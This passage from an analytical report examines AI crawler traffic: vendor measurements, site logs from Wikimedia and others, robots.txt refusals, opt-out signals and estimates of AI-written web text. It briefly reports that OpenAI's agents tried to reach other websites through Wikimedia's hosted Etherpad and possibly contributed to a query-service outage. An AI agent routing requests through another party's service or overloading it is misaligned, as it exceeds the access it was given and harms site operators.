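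Averages of the ratio are unreliable because months with very few referrals dominate them. The "average" of 147,755 for Anthropic in Cloudflare's 2025 table is the plain mean of seven monthly ratios. For April to June 2025, the mean of the monthly figures is about 105,000, but TechnologyChecker's *Search Engine Market Share Q3 2026* (2026) gives 91,702 for the quarter as a whole. The ratio means very little for companies that send almost no visitors. Mistral, a French AI company, had no measurable referrals in September 2026, a ratio of 107,261 in October and 431 in November.

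### What other companies measure

Other companies besides Cloudflare measure bot traffic, using different samples and definitions. *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026) reports figures from 51Degrees, a data company. *The Agentic Web Index* covers the clients of Known Agents, which helps sites track and block bots. Newswav's *Bots account for 29% of web traffic in Q3 2025, report says* summarises a report by Fastly, which delivers and protects websites. Chowdhury gives figures from Imperva, a security company, and Elbeyoglu gives figures from HUMAN.

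| Company | Sample | What it counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51Degrees | Over 3 billion visits in the year to May 2026 | AI bots' share of sessions, without Googlebot | 13%, up from 8% |
| Known Agents | Over 5,000 client sites, 90 days | AI-related share of bot visits | 28%, up 11% on the previous 90 days |
| HUMAN | Its own traffic data for 2025 | Requests from training crawlers | Up 136% |
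| Imperva | All requests to its customers, including those between programs | All automated traffic | 51% in 2024, over 53% in 2025 |
| Fastly | Over 130,000 apps and interfaces, July to September 2025 | All bots | 29% |

Every company in this section that measured AI traffic over time found that it grew. Nearly all of them sell ways to detect or manage bots, so they aren't neutral, and 51Degrees' chief executive has argued publicly that AI bots harm publishers. But these companies compete with one another and collect their own data, so their agreement is some evidence that AI traffic did grow.

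The growth rates from 51Degrees, HUMAN and Cloudflare are not comparable. 51Degrees' finding was reported as a 62.5% increase in AI bot traffic, but 13 ÷ 8 is 1.625, so the figure describes a rise in AI bots' share of sessions. The number of AI bot visits could have grown faster or slower than their share, depending on what other visitors did. HUMAN measured requests and found the steepest growth between August and October 2025, just after Cloudflare's fixed-customer figures ended. Its 136% for the year can therefore be consistent with Cloudflare's 4% for July, especially as Googlebot made up 39% of Cloudflare's total traffic.

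The companies' estimates of total AI traffic are closer. Known Agents' figures imply that AI bots make about 10% of all visits, since bots make 35% of visits and 28% of those are AI-related. In SEOmator's October data from Radar, AI bots make 6.3% of classified requests and mixed-purpose crawlers make another 4.0%.

Measurements from large networks differ on which crawlers are most active. 51Degrees found that Amazon's bot made more than 20 times as many sessions as Anthropic's (4.1% of sessions against 0.19%). On Cloudflare's network, Anthropic's ClaudeBot made nearly three times as many requests as Amazonbot in the second quarter of 2026. Some of the difference may arise because 51Degrees counted sessions, so a crawler that requested thousands of pages in one session could count only once. The mix of sites probably matters too, since a retailer and a software company could find different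 crawlers at the top of their logs.

Figures for bots in general are a poor measure of AI crawling because most of the bots counted have nothing to do with AI companies. The figures also vary. Cloudflare reported that automated programs made 57.5% of HTML page requests in June 2026, but its figure for requests of every kind was 39.3% in October. Fastly's figure was 29% in one report and 49% in another, which Benjamin cites.

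### Training crawls against user fetches

HUMAN found that total AI-driven traffic grew by 187% in 2025, while traffic from training crawlers grew by 136%. If the total includes those crawlers, other AI traffic must have grown by more than 187%.

In Cloudflare's purpose data for 2026, search crawling grew fastest and user fetches remained a small category. Other sources report much larger shares of user fetches. Fastly divides AI traffic into crawlers and fetchers (programs that make user fetches). In the third quarter of 2025, fetchers made up at least 29% of its AI traffic in every region, with the lowest share in Asia-Pacific. Cloudflare Radar's figure for user fetches in that quarter is 1.8%, or about 4% without mixed-purpose crawlers.

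Radar's own datasets are also inconsistent. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude-User made 8.3% of all bot requests on Cloudflare's network, about two-thirds of Googlebot's 12.9%. In the separate AI-bot dataset that Cloudflare uses to classify crawling by purpose, all programs that fetch pages at a user's request together made only about a ninth as many requests as Googlebot that month. The purpose data therefore seem to leave out most of Claude-User's requests and probably understate how much AI traffic comes from people asking questions.

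ChatGPT agent, which browses the web to do tasks for users, raises the same difficulty. It made 57.5% of OpenAI's bot requests in November 2026, more than twice GPTBot's 24.5%, but Radar's list of AI-bot user agents doesn't include it. OpenAI's share of all bot traffic rose from 4.7% in September to 12.0% in November, and ChatGPT agent accounts for 6.9 points of the November figure. Some of that increase may come from a change in counting, because Radar's monthly data didn't list the agent between May and September.

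## What single websites see in their own logs

Cloudflare's figures mostly count crawlers that give a recognisable name. People who run a single website can look at every request, including those without such a name, and they know what their ordinary traffic looks like. Since late 2024, many of them have reported surges of automated visits and blamed AI companies. Their logs are usually good evidence that the visitors were programs, but much weaker evidence of who ran the programs or whether the pages went into a training set.

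### Wikimedia

The best-known account comes from the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reported that the bandwidth used to download multimedia had grown by 50% since January 2024. It attributed most of the growth to programs copying images for AI models from Wikimedia Commons, the foundation's library of 144 million images, videos and other files. One photograph can use as much bandwidth as hundreds of pages of plain text, so this figure is poor evidence about text crawling. *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* (Petrillo and Müller, July 2025), a set of slides, shortened the finding to a 50% increase in bandwidth, without mentioning that it applied to multimedia.

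Wikimedia staff also found that bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the traffic that costs the most to serve. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in data centres close to readers, but a request for a page that nobody nearby has opened lately has to go to a core data centre, which costs more. Bots make more of these requests because they read in bulk and open pages that few people visit. If the two percentages cover comparable requests, a bot's page view was about 3.4 times as likely as a person's to need a core data centre ((65 ÷ 35) ÷ (35 ÷ 65)).

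Wikimedia's engineers identified these bots by behaviour rather than by name, after noticing that only a fraction of the visitors reaching the core data centres ran the page's JavaScript, as a browser would. This is a reasonable test for automation, but it would miss a bot that drives a real browser, and it may not distinguish a search crawler or a student's download script from an AI company's crawler. Mueller and colleagues wrote that the bots were collecting training data for language models "and other use cases", but gave no breakdown.

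Wikimedia may also have caused some of the scraping itself. HaeB, a Wikipedia editor, pointed out in the comments that anyone can download Wikipedia's text in bulk, but that the foundation had offered no such download of the Commons files for over a decade. Someone who wanted a large set of images had to request them one at a time. Under the foundation's updated rules, bots should stay below 25 megabits per second when fetching media. At that speed, copying Commons would take about a year and a half even if its files averaged only one megabyte.

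Mueller replied that bots also scrape material that Wikimedia offers in bulk, and their operators probably prefer one tool that works on any website. If she is right, the number of requests partly reflects how crude the tools are, and a company could need far less from Wikimedia than the company's traffic suggests.

Wikimedia's later findings suggest that even bot counts are uncertain. Wikipedia recorded unusually high traffic in May and June 2025, much of it from Brazil, and most of it looked human at first. After updating its detection system and re-examining traffic from March to August, the foundation concluded that bots built to imitate people had made a large part of the extra visits, according to the heise online article *Wikipedia*. The article notes that such bots often collect training text, but that search engines also typically send automated visitors.

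In March 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation told developers that automated traffic was still putting an unsustainable load on its systems, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026). About 33% of requests to its APIs, the interfaces it provides for programs, came from unidentified senders, and the foundation announced lower limits for them. Some of these senders may have been volunteers who hadn't set a user agent for their tools.

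In the newest Wikimedia case, the foundation said in October 2026 that it had found activity by OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, and that heavy traffic from them had possibly contributed to a partial outage of its Wikidata Query Service in May. OpenAI did not dispute this in its statement and said it was working with Wikimedia to analyse the activity, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026).

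InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the Wikimedia Foundation's findings, reports that OpenAI's agents crawled millions of pages, mostly on Commons and Wikidata, the foundation's database of facts. They also sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Query Service. Agents fetch pages for many kinds of tasks, so millions of requests from an AI company don't by themselves show that it was collecting training text.

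### Code hosts and a 3D-model shop

Free-software projects made similar complaints in early 2025. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) drew on complaints collected by the writer Niccolò Venerandi and cited the example of Drew DeVault, founder of the code host SourceHut.

Sites that host code are unusually easy to overload because they can generate a page for each version of each file. A project with 5,000 files and 20,000 recorded changes could have up to 100 million such pages, nearly all of them copies or near-copies of others. A crawler that follows every link may request many of them, even though one command can copy the whole project and its history. A crawler can therefore cause heavy traffic at a code host while collecting very little new text.

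Triplegangers, a company that sells ready-made 3D models, had so many visits from OpenAI's crawlers in January 2025 that its online shop went down, according to Processor's *AI crawlers are making even the most generous websites miserable*. The shop can check a claim like this by comparing the addresses in its log with OpenAI's published lists.

### Libraries, archives and repositories

In April 2025 the GLAM-E Lab, which works on opening up the online collections of galleries, libraries, archives and museums, asked such institutions about their traffic. Weinberg reported in *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* that 39 of the 43 that replied had seen an increase. Twenty-seven of them attributed at least part of the increase to bots, seven thought bots might be responsible, three did not, and two weren't sure how to measure it.

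Weinberg writes in his summary that the 27 respondents blamed "AI training data bots", but the survey question was only about "bot traffic". He calls attribution "more art than science" and acknowledges that institutions with bot trouble were more likely to reply. Many had no earlier count to compare with. Google Analytics leaves bots out by default, so some institutions learned about the bots only when their site went down.

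The collections' traffic records clearly show automated visits. One collection normally had about 500 visits a day, but about once a month it had around 10,000. Another went from 600,000 visitors in February 2025 to a million in March. Respondents called these visitors AI scrapers mainly because of how they behaved, though one shared a chart of ten named bots, including Amazon's, Anthropic's and Apple's. Another respondent had trouble with AI scrapers and search crawlers arriving together and couldn't tell which had caused the failure.

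Weinberg also describes a case from February 2025, when the Perseus Digital Library, a collection of Greek and Roman texts, said that machines on Alibaba's network were overloading it to collect training text. Alibaba trains its own models but also rents out cloud servers, so the machines' addresses alone can't show whether Alibaba or one of its customers sent the requests.

In April 2025, the Confederation of Open Access Repositories (COAR) ran a second survey, this one of repositories, the sites where universities and other institutions store research papers and data. *The impact of AI bots and crawlers on open repositories* (Shearer and Walk, 2025) reports on the 66 responses. According to Knowledgespeak, over 90% of respondents encountered AI bots regularly, often more than once a week.

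COAR could not be sure that these were AI bots. Knowledgespeak's *COAR forms task force to address disruptive AI Bots in repositories* describes the aggressive crawlers as "often assumed to be AI bots". UKSG's *Mitigating the impact of AI bots* (2026), which covers the follow-up work, blames "badly-behaved bots" and adds that some repositories' defences also blocked legitimate users.

Some of this traffic collected nothing. The Open Scholarship Policy Observatory at the University of Victoria reports that bots can get stuck in endless loops and make thousands of requests for links that don't work. OpenAIRE's *Addressing the impact of AI bots on repositories* announces a working group to gather evidence from repositories throughout 2026, and this may produce better data.

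### A water-testing organisation's logs

The Community Science Institute in Ithaca, New York, tests water quality and publishes the results. In *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with LOGRIP*, Hoetzlein (2025) analysed 20 days of the institute's logs, which held over 150,000 page requests, or about 7,500 a day. He estimated that 80–95% of the requests came from AI bots and crawlers.

He had two reasons. The visitors came from all over the world, although the data cover only New York State. And when he plotted the requests by time and IP address, most points formed regular patterns that people don't produce, such as one address requesting pages around the clock for days.

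Hoetzlein then wrote a program, Logrip, that blocks any address that breaks at least one of its rules. With the default settings, the main ones are:

- more than 100 requests in a day;
- more than six hours between the first and last request of a day, after subtracting the longest gap;
- more than five days in a row with over four hours of activity;
- more than 40 requests a minute, from an address that averages over 40 a day.

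Logrip next groups neighbouring addresses and applies the rules to each group. Sixty machines that each made 20 requests a day would pass individually, but as a group they would make 1,200 and break the first rule. Grouping matters because most requests in the institute's log stayed within ordinary rate limits.

Logrip's blocklist would have removed 94% of the traffic, which Hoetzlein presents as agreeing with his estimate. This is weak support for the estimate, since both numbers come from the same patterns in the same log. Some of the blocked visitors may also have been people, because a school or office sharing one IP address could easily be active for more than six hours a day.

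Even if nearly all of the blocked visitors were programs, the evidence does not support calling them "AI". Logrip's rules ignore what each visitor requested, and Hoetzlein writes that he does not know whether the crawlers were collecting data for search engines, databases or AI training. The 80–95% is best understood as an estimate of automated traffic, and AI companies are responsible for an unknown part of it.

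Like Wikimedia, the institute offered tools for downloading its data in bulk, but the crawlers crawled its pages anyway. It began blocking bots because they slowed the site for people, though it did not object to their having the data.

### Verified fetches on one site

Watanabe and Nakayashiki took the opposite approach in their study of Glasp, a site of YouTube summaries, and counted only AI assistants' requests that Cloudflare had verified. They also fixed their predictions and analysis plan before the four-week study period began on October 27, 2026, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. But they kept the plan in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm the timing.

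The researchers made three predictions about user fetches. They expected ChatGPT to return more often to pages without an article than to pages with one, but after adjustment it returned to pages without one 0.84 times as often. That gap nearly vanished when they counted every fetch. As they predicted, pages with an article got more visitors from AI assistants, by a factor of about 2.4. They also predicted that many of the pages ChatGPT fetched would have had no recent visit from Google's or Bing's main crawler, and 57.8% had had none in the previous three to four weeks. Google and Bing may still have had those pages in their indexes from earlier crawls.

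Almost all the verified user fetches came from ChatGPT-User, and fewer than 0.2% came from Anthropic's Claude-User. The researchers did not study training crawlers' visits and withheld all absolute counts, so OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, might have made more requests than ChatGPT-User or far fewer. The study does show that people's questions can lead an AI company's programs to visit tens of thousands of pages on one site in a month, without any training crawl.

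User fetches also brought far more visitors per page fetched than crawling in general. Glasp had one visit from ChatGPT for every 1.24 verified ChatGPT-User fetches, whereas Cloudflare's November ratio for OpenAI was one referral for every 1,493 pages crawled. Glasp's ratio is expected to be much lower, because it leaves out training and search crawls and counts visitors whom ChatGPT tagged but who arrived without a referrer.

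For each bot name, the researchers calculated the share of requests that Cloudflare didn't verify. They also checked how many of the unverified requests came from outside the networks they expected the company to use:

| Name in the request | Unverified | Unverified and from an unexpected network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPTBot | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| ClaudeBot | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| ChatGPT-User | 50.6% | 1.0% |
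| Claude-User | 99.8% | 13.1% |
| PerplexityBot | 91.6% | 5.4% |
| Perplexity-User | 100% | 99.1% |
| Googlebot | 45.3% | 1.4% |

On this site, at least, almost all the requests labeled as the two training crawlers, GPTBot and ClaudeBot, were genuine. The names of the user-fetch programs were less reliable. Half the requests labeled ChatGPT-User were unverified, but they matched the verified ones almost one for one each day, so they were probably second log entries for the same fetches, and counting every line would have counted most fetches twice.

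Verified Claude-User requests made up less than 0.2% of all verified user fetches, but this may mostly reflect failed verification, because Cloudflare verified only about 0.2% of the requests with that name. If all the requests naming Claude-User were genuine, there could have been roughly as many as there were verified ChatGPT-User fetches. Most came from cloud networks that Anthropic uses, but other customers use those networks too.

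### Scrapers that hide their names and scrapers for hire

Counts of named crawlers leave out programs that hide their identity. Weinberg cites a November 2024 post by Bridget Almas, who warned library technologists that some harvesters changed their user agent with each request and that one had used over 200 IP addresses at once. Respondents to his survey described swarms of bots coming from hundreds of thousands or millions of addresses around the world. Each address made few requests, and some bots seemed to imitate human browsing. Some addresses belonged to small regional internet providers, which may be earning money by letting scrapers use them.

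Weinberg's respondents generally thought that bigger companies identified their crawlers truthfully and that lesser-known operators were less careful. If they are right, counts based on declared names are fairly accurate for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic but miss more crawlers from other operators. Petrillo and Müller report that several teams in one company may take the same data from Wikimedia, and that large companies don't always have an overview of their own traffic.

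Weinberg notes that some companies build training datasets for clients as well as for themselves. A developer that buys such a dataset, like one that uses Common Crawl's archive, never appears in the scraped sites' logs.

A site may have no record of scraping if its text was copied from another site. In October 2025, Reddit sued Perplexity and three data-scraping firms, alleging that the firms had taken Reddit posts from Google's search results. Reddit would have no log entries for this copying, because the requests went to Google. According to its complaint, Reddit planted a test post that only Google's search engine could reach, and the contents appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours. These are one side's allegations about a search product, so they are evidence of scraping by hired firms but not of scraping for training.

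Even a real address can mislead. InternetUA reports that OpenAI's agents tried to fetch data from other websites through Etherpad, a note-taking tool that Wikimedia hosts. The attempts failed, but if they had worked, those websites would probably have logged the visits as coming from Wikimedia.

Many undeclared scrapers have nothing to do with AI, since companies also scrape the web to compare prices or check search rankings. Suppose a site's log has 100,000 requests, of which 20,000 come from verified AI crawlers, 50,000 from undeclared programs and 30,000 from people. AI companies then account for between 20% and 70% of the requests, and the log alone can't narrow that range.

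Declared crawler counts are therefore a lower bound on how much AI companies collect, and the size of the undercount may change over time. Training crawlers' share of requests has fallen since June 2026, which could mean that AI companies want less web text or that they have begun to buy more of it from firms that scrape under other names.

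## How many sites refuse AI crawlers

Training crawls can also fall because websites refuse AI crawlers, so a drop doesn't necessarily mean that AI companies want less web text. Site owners can refuse in several ways, and each has to be measured differently.

The mildest is a request in robots.txt. An invented file for the lentil soup site might read:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /admin/

User-agent: GPTBot
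Disallow: /
Allow: /about/
```

A crawler follows the group of lines that names it and ignores the general group. Within a group, the rule with the longest matching path applies. GPTBot should therefore fetch only pages under /about/, while crawlers the file doesn't name may fetch everything outside /admin/. Most published statistics are about robots.txt because anyone can read these files and the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages, keeps past versions.

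A server can also refuse to send the page, typically with a 403 error. Outside researchers can test for this only by sending requests under the crawler's name.

Contracts and paywalls are harder to count. A site's terms of service may forbid scraping, or a publisher may license its text to only one developer. A paywalled page can return a 200 status code with only the opening paragraph, so the log shows a successful crawl. Researchers have to read the terms site by site, and they can't see private licences.

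A site owner whose server blocks GPTBot from every file, including robots.txt, in effect withdraws any request in that file not to crawl the site. Under the robots.txt standard, a crawler that gets a 403 error when it asks for the file may assume that the site has no restrictions.

### News sites

In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues audited the robots.txt files and terms of service of 14,000 websites whose text is in widely used training collections. They found that restrictions rose rapidly over 2023 and 2024, most often against OpenAI's crawlers, and that some sites' stated policies did not match what they enforced.

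In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026) used archived robots.txt files to track how many news sites disallowed AI crawlers. In September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot, 23% of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler. By May 2025, nearly 60% did.

The researchers' main comparison covered 3,369 reputable sites and 710 misinformation sites, as classified by Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news outlets. They looked for 63 AI user agents in the sites' robots.txt files. Among sites with a valid file, 60.0% of the reputable ones and 9.1% of the misinformation ones fully disallowed at least one AI crawler. If working sites without a robots.txt file are included, the shares are about 58% (1,908 of 3,299) and 7% (45 of 672).

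Refusing one crawler out of 63 is a weak test, and the list includes user-fetch programs such as ChatGPT-User. But over half of the reputable sites refused GPTBot. Between 40% and 50% refused CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, so developers who rely on that archive lose new pages from those sites too.

The researchers also tested for server refusals by sending requests under the crawlers' names. About 17% of the reputable sites and 10% of the misinformation sites refused both ClaudeBot and Anthropic-AI, an older Anthropic name. Only about half of those reputable sites had matching rules in robots.txt, so a count of robots.txt files misses the rest. The test could overcount refusals, because a site that checks IP addresses would refuse a researcher posing as ClaudeBot even if it allowed the real one.

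News publishers may lose readers when they block AI crawlers. Zhao and Berman (2026) found in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* that about 75% of top news publishers had disallowed AI crawlers in robots.txt, mostly in the second half of 2023. Using data from before May 2024, they compared these publishers with others that blocked later or never, and estimated that weekly visits fell by 7% within six weeks of blocking. A panel that recorded only people's browsing gave a similar but less precise estimate, so the loss of bot visits probably doesn't explain the whole fall.

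The 7% figure is uncertain because the main sample had only 30 newspapers and because publishers chose when to block, so whatever led a publisher to block that month may also have affected its traffic. Still, some publishers removed their blocks in 2024.

### Startups

Companies that want to be found rarely refuse AI crawlers. On October 7, 2026, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues read the robots.txt files of 600 randomly sampled business-software and finance companies backed by the startup investor Y Combinator for *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026). AEO and GEO refer to the work of getting a site into AI answers, and the researchers' company sells measurements of how well sites do at it.

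Of the 569 sites with a usable result, 18 (3.2%, 95% interval 2.0% to 4.9%) blocked at least one training crawler, and three blocked an AI search crawler. GPTBot's name appeared in 98 files, but only 11 sites blocked it on any of the six common paths that the researchers checked, so at least 87 sites named GPTBot and left those pages open to it. Treating every mention of GPTBot as a refusal would give about nine times as many refusals as the researchers found.

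More than 50% of reputable news sites refuse GPTBot, compared with 1.9% of these startups. The studies are more than a year apart and define a block slightly differently, but that can't explain a gap this large. News publishers have text worth selling, while startups mostly have marketing pages and documentation, so a single percentage for "the web" would depend almost entirely on the mix of sites.

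### Which crawlers obey robots.txt

Two papers from the 2025 Internet Measurement Conference address whether crawlers obey these requests. Liu and colleagues found that major AI crawlers generally respect robots.txt. Kim and colleagues put controlled robots.txt files on their own servers and recorded which self-declared bots fetched and obeyed them. Compliance varied with the type of bot and fell as the rules became stricter. AI bots complied only moderately, though some of the bots that disobeyed were impostors using a crawler's name, according to Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues.

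These results are compatible because Liu's finding is about large companies' crawlers, while Kim's covers any bot that identified itself. We can infer little from either finding about scrapers that pose as ordinary browsers.

According to *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026), most of the largest American and European developers have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them to follow machine-readable preferences.

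### Cloudflare's defaults

A network such as Cloudflare can refuse crawlers for millions of sites at once. According to The Decoder, it gave customers a one-click block for AI crawlers in July 2024. In July 2025, it made blocking the default for new domains. Cloudflare (2025) announced that by September 2025, more than 3.8 million domains were using its managed robots.txt service to refuse the use of their content for AI training.

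*Your site, your rules* (Lee and Becker, July 1, 2026) announced that Cloudflare would introduce stricter defaults for new domains on September 15, blocking training crawlers and agents on pages with ads while allowing search crawlers. According to Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare’s AI Crawler Rules Can Block Googlebot*, the same defaults would apply to existing free customers who hadn't changed their settings.

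The more drastic rule covered mixed-purpose crawlers, which Cloudflare would judge by their most restricted use. Any site that blocked training would also block Googlebot, Microsoft's Bingbot and Apple's Applebot, and could lose its place in search results. The rule would have put pressure on the three companies to run separate crawlers for search and training, as Cloudflare wanted.

Cloudflare dropped that rule for sites that already blocked training. On September 15, it added a setting called Disallow AI Training, which Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) presented as an approach shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft. The setting still blocks training-only crawlers, including those of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot can keep fetching pages, but Cloudflare adds a no-training request to the site's robots.txt.

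*Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 17% of sites on Cloudflare's network blocked AI training, and that Cloudflare turned those blocks into requests. A site now refuses the three mixed-purpose crawlers outright only if its owner chooses a stricter setting, either for the whole site or just for pages with ads. Fewer than 1% of sites refuse search crawlers.

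The 17% figure covers a broader mix of sites than the news and startup studies, but it doesn't count only deliberate decisions, because Cloudflare sets defaults for its customers.

Southern (2026) reports in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* that Google and Apple already honoured training opt-outs in September, while Microsoft's support for the robots.txt version was still pending. Microsoft has since promised to honour a shared no-training signal from February 1, 2027. Until then, Cloudflare's no-training line has no effect on Bingbot.

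On October 30, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a shared signal for opting out of AI training. A site owner writes an ordinary robots.txt group but puts `__usage_ai-training` where a crawler's name would go, and the rules apply to every participating company. Google aims to support it in early 2027 and OpenAI "in the coming months", while Anthropic has started work but given no date, according to *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026).

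The signal comes from an individual proposal by Anthropic's Kevin Kelley, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, has not endorsed it. Cooper expects that adoption by the four companies could still make it a standard in practice.

The signal doesn't forbid crawling, but it lets a crawler that collects pages only for training skip the ones it can't use, as TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* explains. If many sites adopt the signal, GPTBot's requests could fall while Googlebot's stay the same, even if Google and OpenAI both fully honour it.

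### Googlebot

Google keeps access that competitors lose, because few publishers will risk their place in its search results by refusing Googlebot. According to Cloudflare, Google can access about twice as much web content as leading AI companies can (Campbell 2026, *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies*). Cloudflare has campaigned for Google to split its crawler, so it has an interest in the comparison.

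The comparison also measures what Google can fetch, which may be more than it is allowed to train on. A site can opt out of Gemini training by disallowing Google-Extended, without affecting its place in Google Search. Between 40% and 50% of reputable news sites did so in the study by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues. If Google honours these opt-outs, the upper estimate that 88% of crawler requests in June 2026 could feed training is too high, because it includes Googlebot's visits to these sites.

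Refusing Google-Extended also stops Google from using a site's pages for grounding in its Gemini apps, which means basing an answer on retrieved pages, so the site may lose citations there. Google plans to treat the shared no-training signal the same way. Microsoft lets sites decide about training and grounding separately while staying in Bing's results (Schwartz, 2026, *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*).

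Google-Extended doesn't cover the AI features in Google Search. By June 2026, Britain's competition regulator had ordered Google to offer an opt-out from those features, and Google was launching a test version, according to PPC Land.

### How blocking distorts the evidence

Suppose GPTBot requests 10,000 pages a month from each of two sites, and both decide to refuse it. The first adds a rule to robots.txt, which GPTBot obeys, so it now requests only that file, perhaps 30 times a month. The second site's server refuses the requests, but GPTBot keeps making them, so the log records 10,000 refusals a month. Total requests fall by about half, from 20,000 to 10,030, although GPTBot now collects no pages from either site and OpenAI may want the text as much as before.

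Server refusals make AI crawlers seem to collect more pages than they do, while robots.txt rules can make an AI company seem less interested in crawling than it is. Refusals probably account for some of the crawler requests on Cloudflare's network that didn't return a page. Some of GPTBot's decline during 2026 may come from sites that disallowed it in robots.txt, but request counts can't distinguish this from a fall in demand.

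Blocking also affects the argument that human text is running out, because withheld text looks much the same to a developer as text that nobody wrote. A newspaper that refuses GPTBot keeps publishing, but a developer that obeys robots.txt can't collect the new articles.

In the news study, over half of the reputable sites disallowed GPTBot, but fewer than 5% of the misinformation sites did. Misinformation sites made up 13% of the sites with a robots.txt file (493 of 3,672), so they were at least 22% of the sites still open to GPTBot. These are shares of sites in a chosen sample, so they don't measure the share of misinformation in anyone's training data, which also depends on how much each site publishes and on the developer's filters.

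Developers mostly lose recent text when sites block their crawlers, since they can keep training on their older copies. Companies also don't all lose the same text, because a publisher that generally refuses crawlers may license its articles to one developer.

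## How much of the crawled web is still written by people

Researchers estimate how much of the crawled web comes from chatbots by running samples of archived pages through AI-text detectors. The best-known estimates from 2026 are 10%, 35% and 50%. They aren't directly comparable, because they cover different kinds of pages and define AI writing differently.

### Where the three figures come from

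The 10% figure for July 2026 comes from the Pew Research Center, where Samuel Bestvater and colleagues drew 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. Pew ran the pages through Open Pangram, a free detector from Pangram, which sells AI detection. Open Pangram scores each text from 0 (entirely human) to 1 (entirely AI). The 10% is the share of pages that scored at least 0.2, so it includes pages that a person wrote and a chatbot then substantially edited.

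Among pages in Pew's July sample dated after November 30, 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, 35% showed signs of AI writing. But only 10% to 15% of web pages carry a publication date in their code, so that figure is based on at most about 1,500 pages. These pages probably aren't typical either, since blog posts are more likely to have dates than business homepages.

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) report that Pangram's commercial detector classified up to 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. They sampled web addresses from August 2022 to May 2025 and retrieved the oldest copy of each from the Internet Archive. They then tested the longest paragraph on each page, excluding those that had fewer than 100 words or weren't in English. The match with Pew's 35% is partly luck, because Pew's figure covers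 everything published from late 2022 to July 2026, while theirs covers what was new in a given month.

The 50% figure comes from Graphite, a marketing agency that helps companies get found through search engines and chatbots. For *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, Graphite took 55,400 English-language articles from Common Crawl with publication dates between January 2020 and March 2026. It averaged the results of three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks. The share of new articles that were primarily AI-generated reached 35.9% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two. It then stayed almost flat for five quarters, from 49.6% in early 2025 to 49.9% in early 2026.

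When the share of AI-written articles is this close to half, small differences in method can change the conclusion. Graphite's earlier study, *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, used a single detector, and its estimates averaged 3.3 points higher than the newer study's. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reported on the newer study and drew nearly the opposite conclusion from almost the same curve.

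### Why all three can be right

| Estimate | What one unit is | Age of the text | What counts as AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew, 10% | A page | Any | Written or substantially edited by AI |
| Pew, 35% | A page with a date | After November 2022 | The same |
| Dolezal and colleagues, up to 35% | A website, judged by one paragraph | New that month | Written or assisted by AI |
| Graphite, 50% | An article | New that quarter | Mostly AI text |

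The age of the pages explains most of the difference between 10% and 35%. Each Common Crawl snapshot mixes new pages with pages that have been online for years, and a page from 2015 can't contain ChatGPT's writing unless somebody has revised it. Suppose the detector flags 35% of the newer pages and, by mistake, 1% of the older ones. It would then flag about 10% of the whole sample if newer pages make up about 26% of it (0.26 × 35 + 0.74 × 1 ≈ 10).

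Most of the pages have no date, and nobody knows how many of those are new. Pages with a recent date can account for at most about 525 (35% of 1,500) of the roughly 1,000 pages that Pew flagged in July, so at least about 475 of the flagged pages had no date or an old one.

Graphite also included only pages whose code labels them as articles and which its own classifier recognised as articles or listicles. This left out product pages, homepages, forum threads and reference pages. Companies publish articles in bulk to attract visitors from search engines, so AI had probably spread further among articles than among new pages generally.

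Counting websites and counting pages can also give very different estimates of AI's share. If one site has 10 human-written pages and another has 990 AI-written ones, AI accounts for half of the sites and 99% of the pages. In practice, AI-dominated sites can be very large. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) found 18 that shared one advertising account and held more than 290,000 posts between them, each credited to an invented author.

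He and Govindan judged whole websites by 15 pages each and counted a site as AI-written only if most of its prose came from a model with little human input. The share was 2.0% among sites first archived in the second half of 2022, peaked at 25.0% in the first half of 2025, and was 20.9% for January to July 2026. These shares are lower than the 35% from the Internet Archive partly because they exclude sites where people write the text and a chatbot polishes it.

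The line between writing and editing matters little for Graphite's articles. Pangram found AI-assisted text in only 1.9% of them, so moving the line would hardly change the 50%. It matters much more in American newspapers. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) reports that 9.1% of articles contained AI text. Only 5.2% of articles were fully AI-generated, and the rest of the 9.1% mixed AI and human writing.

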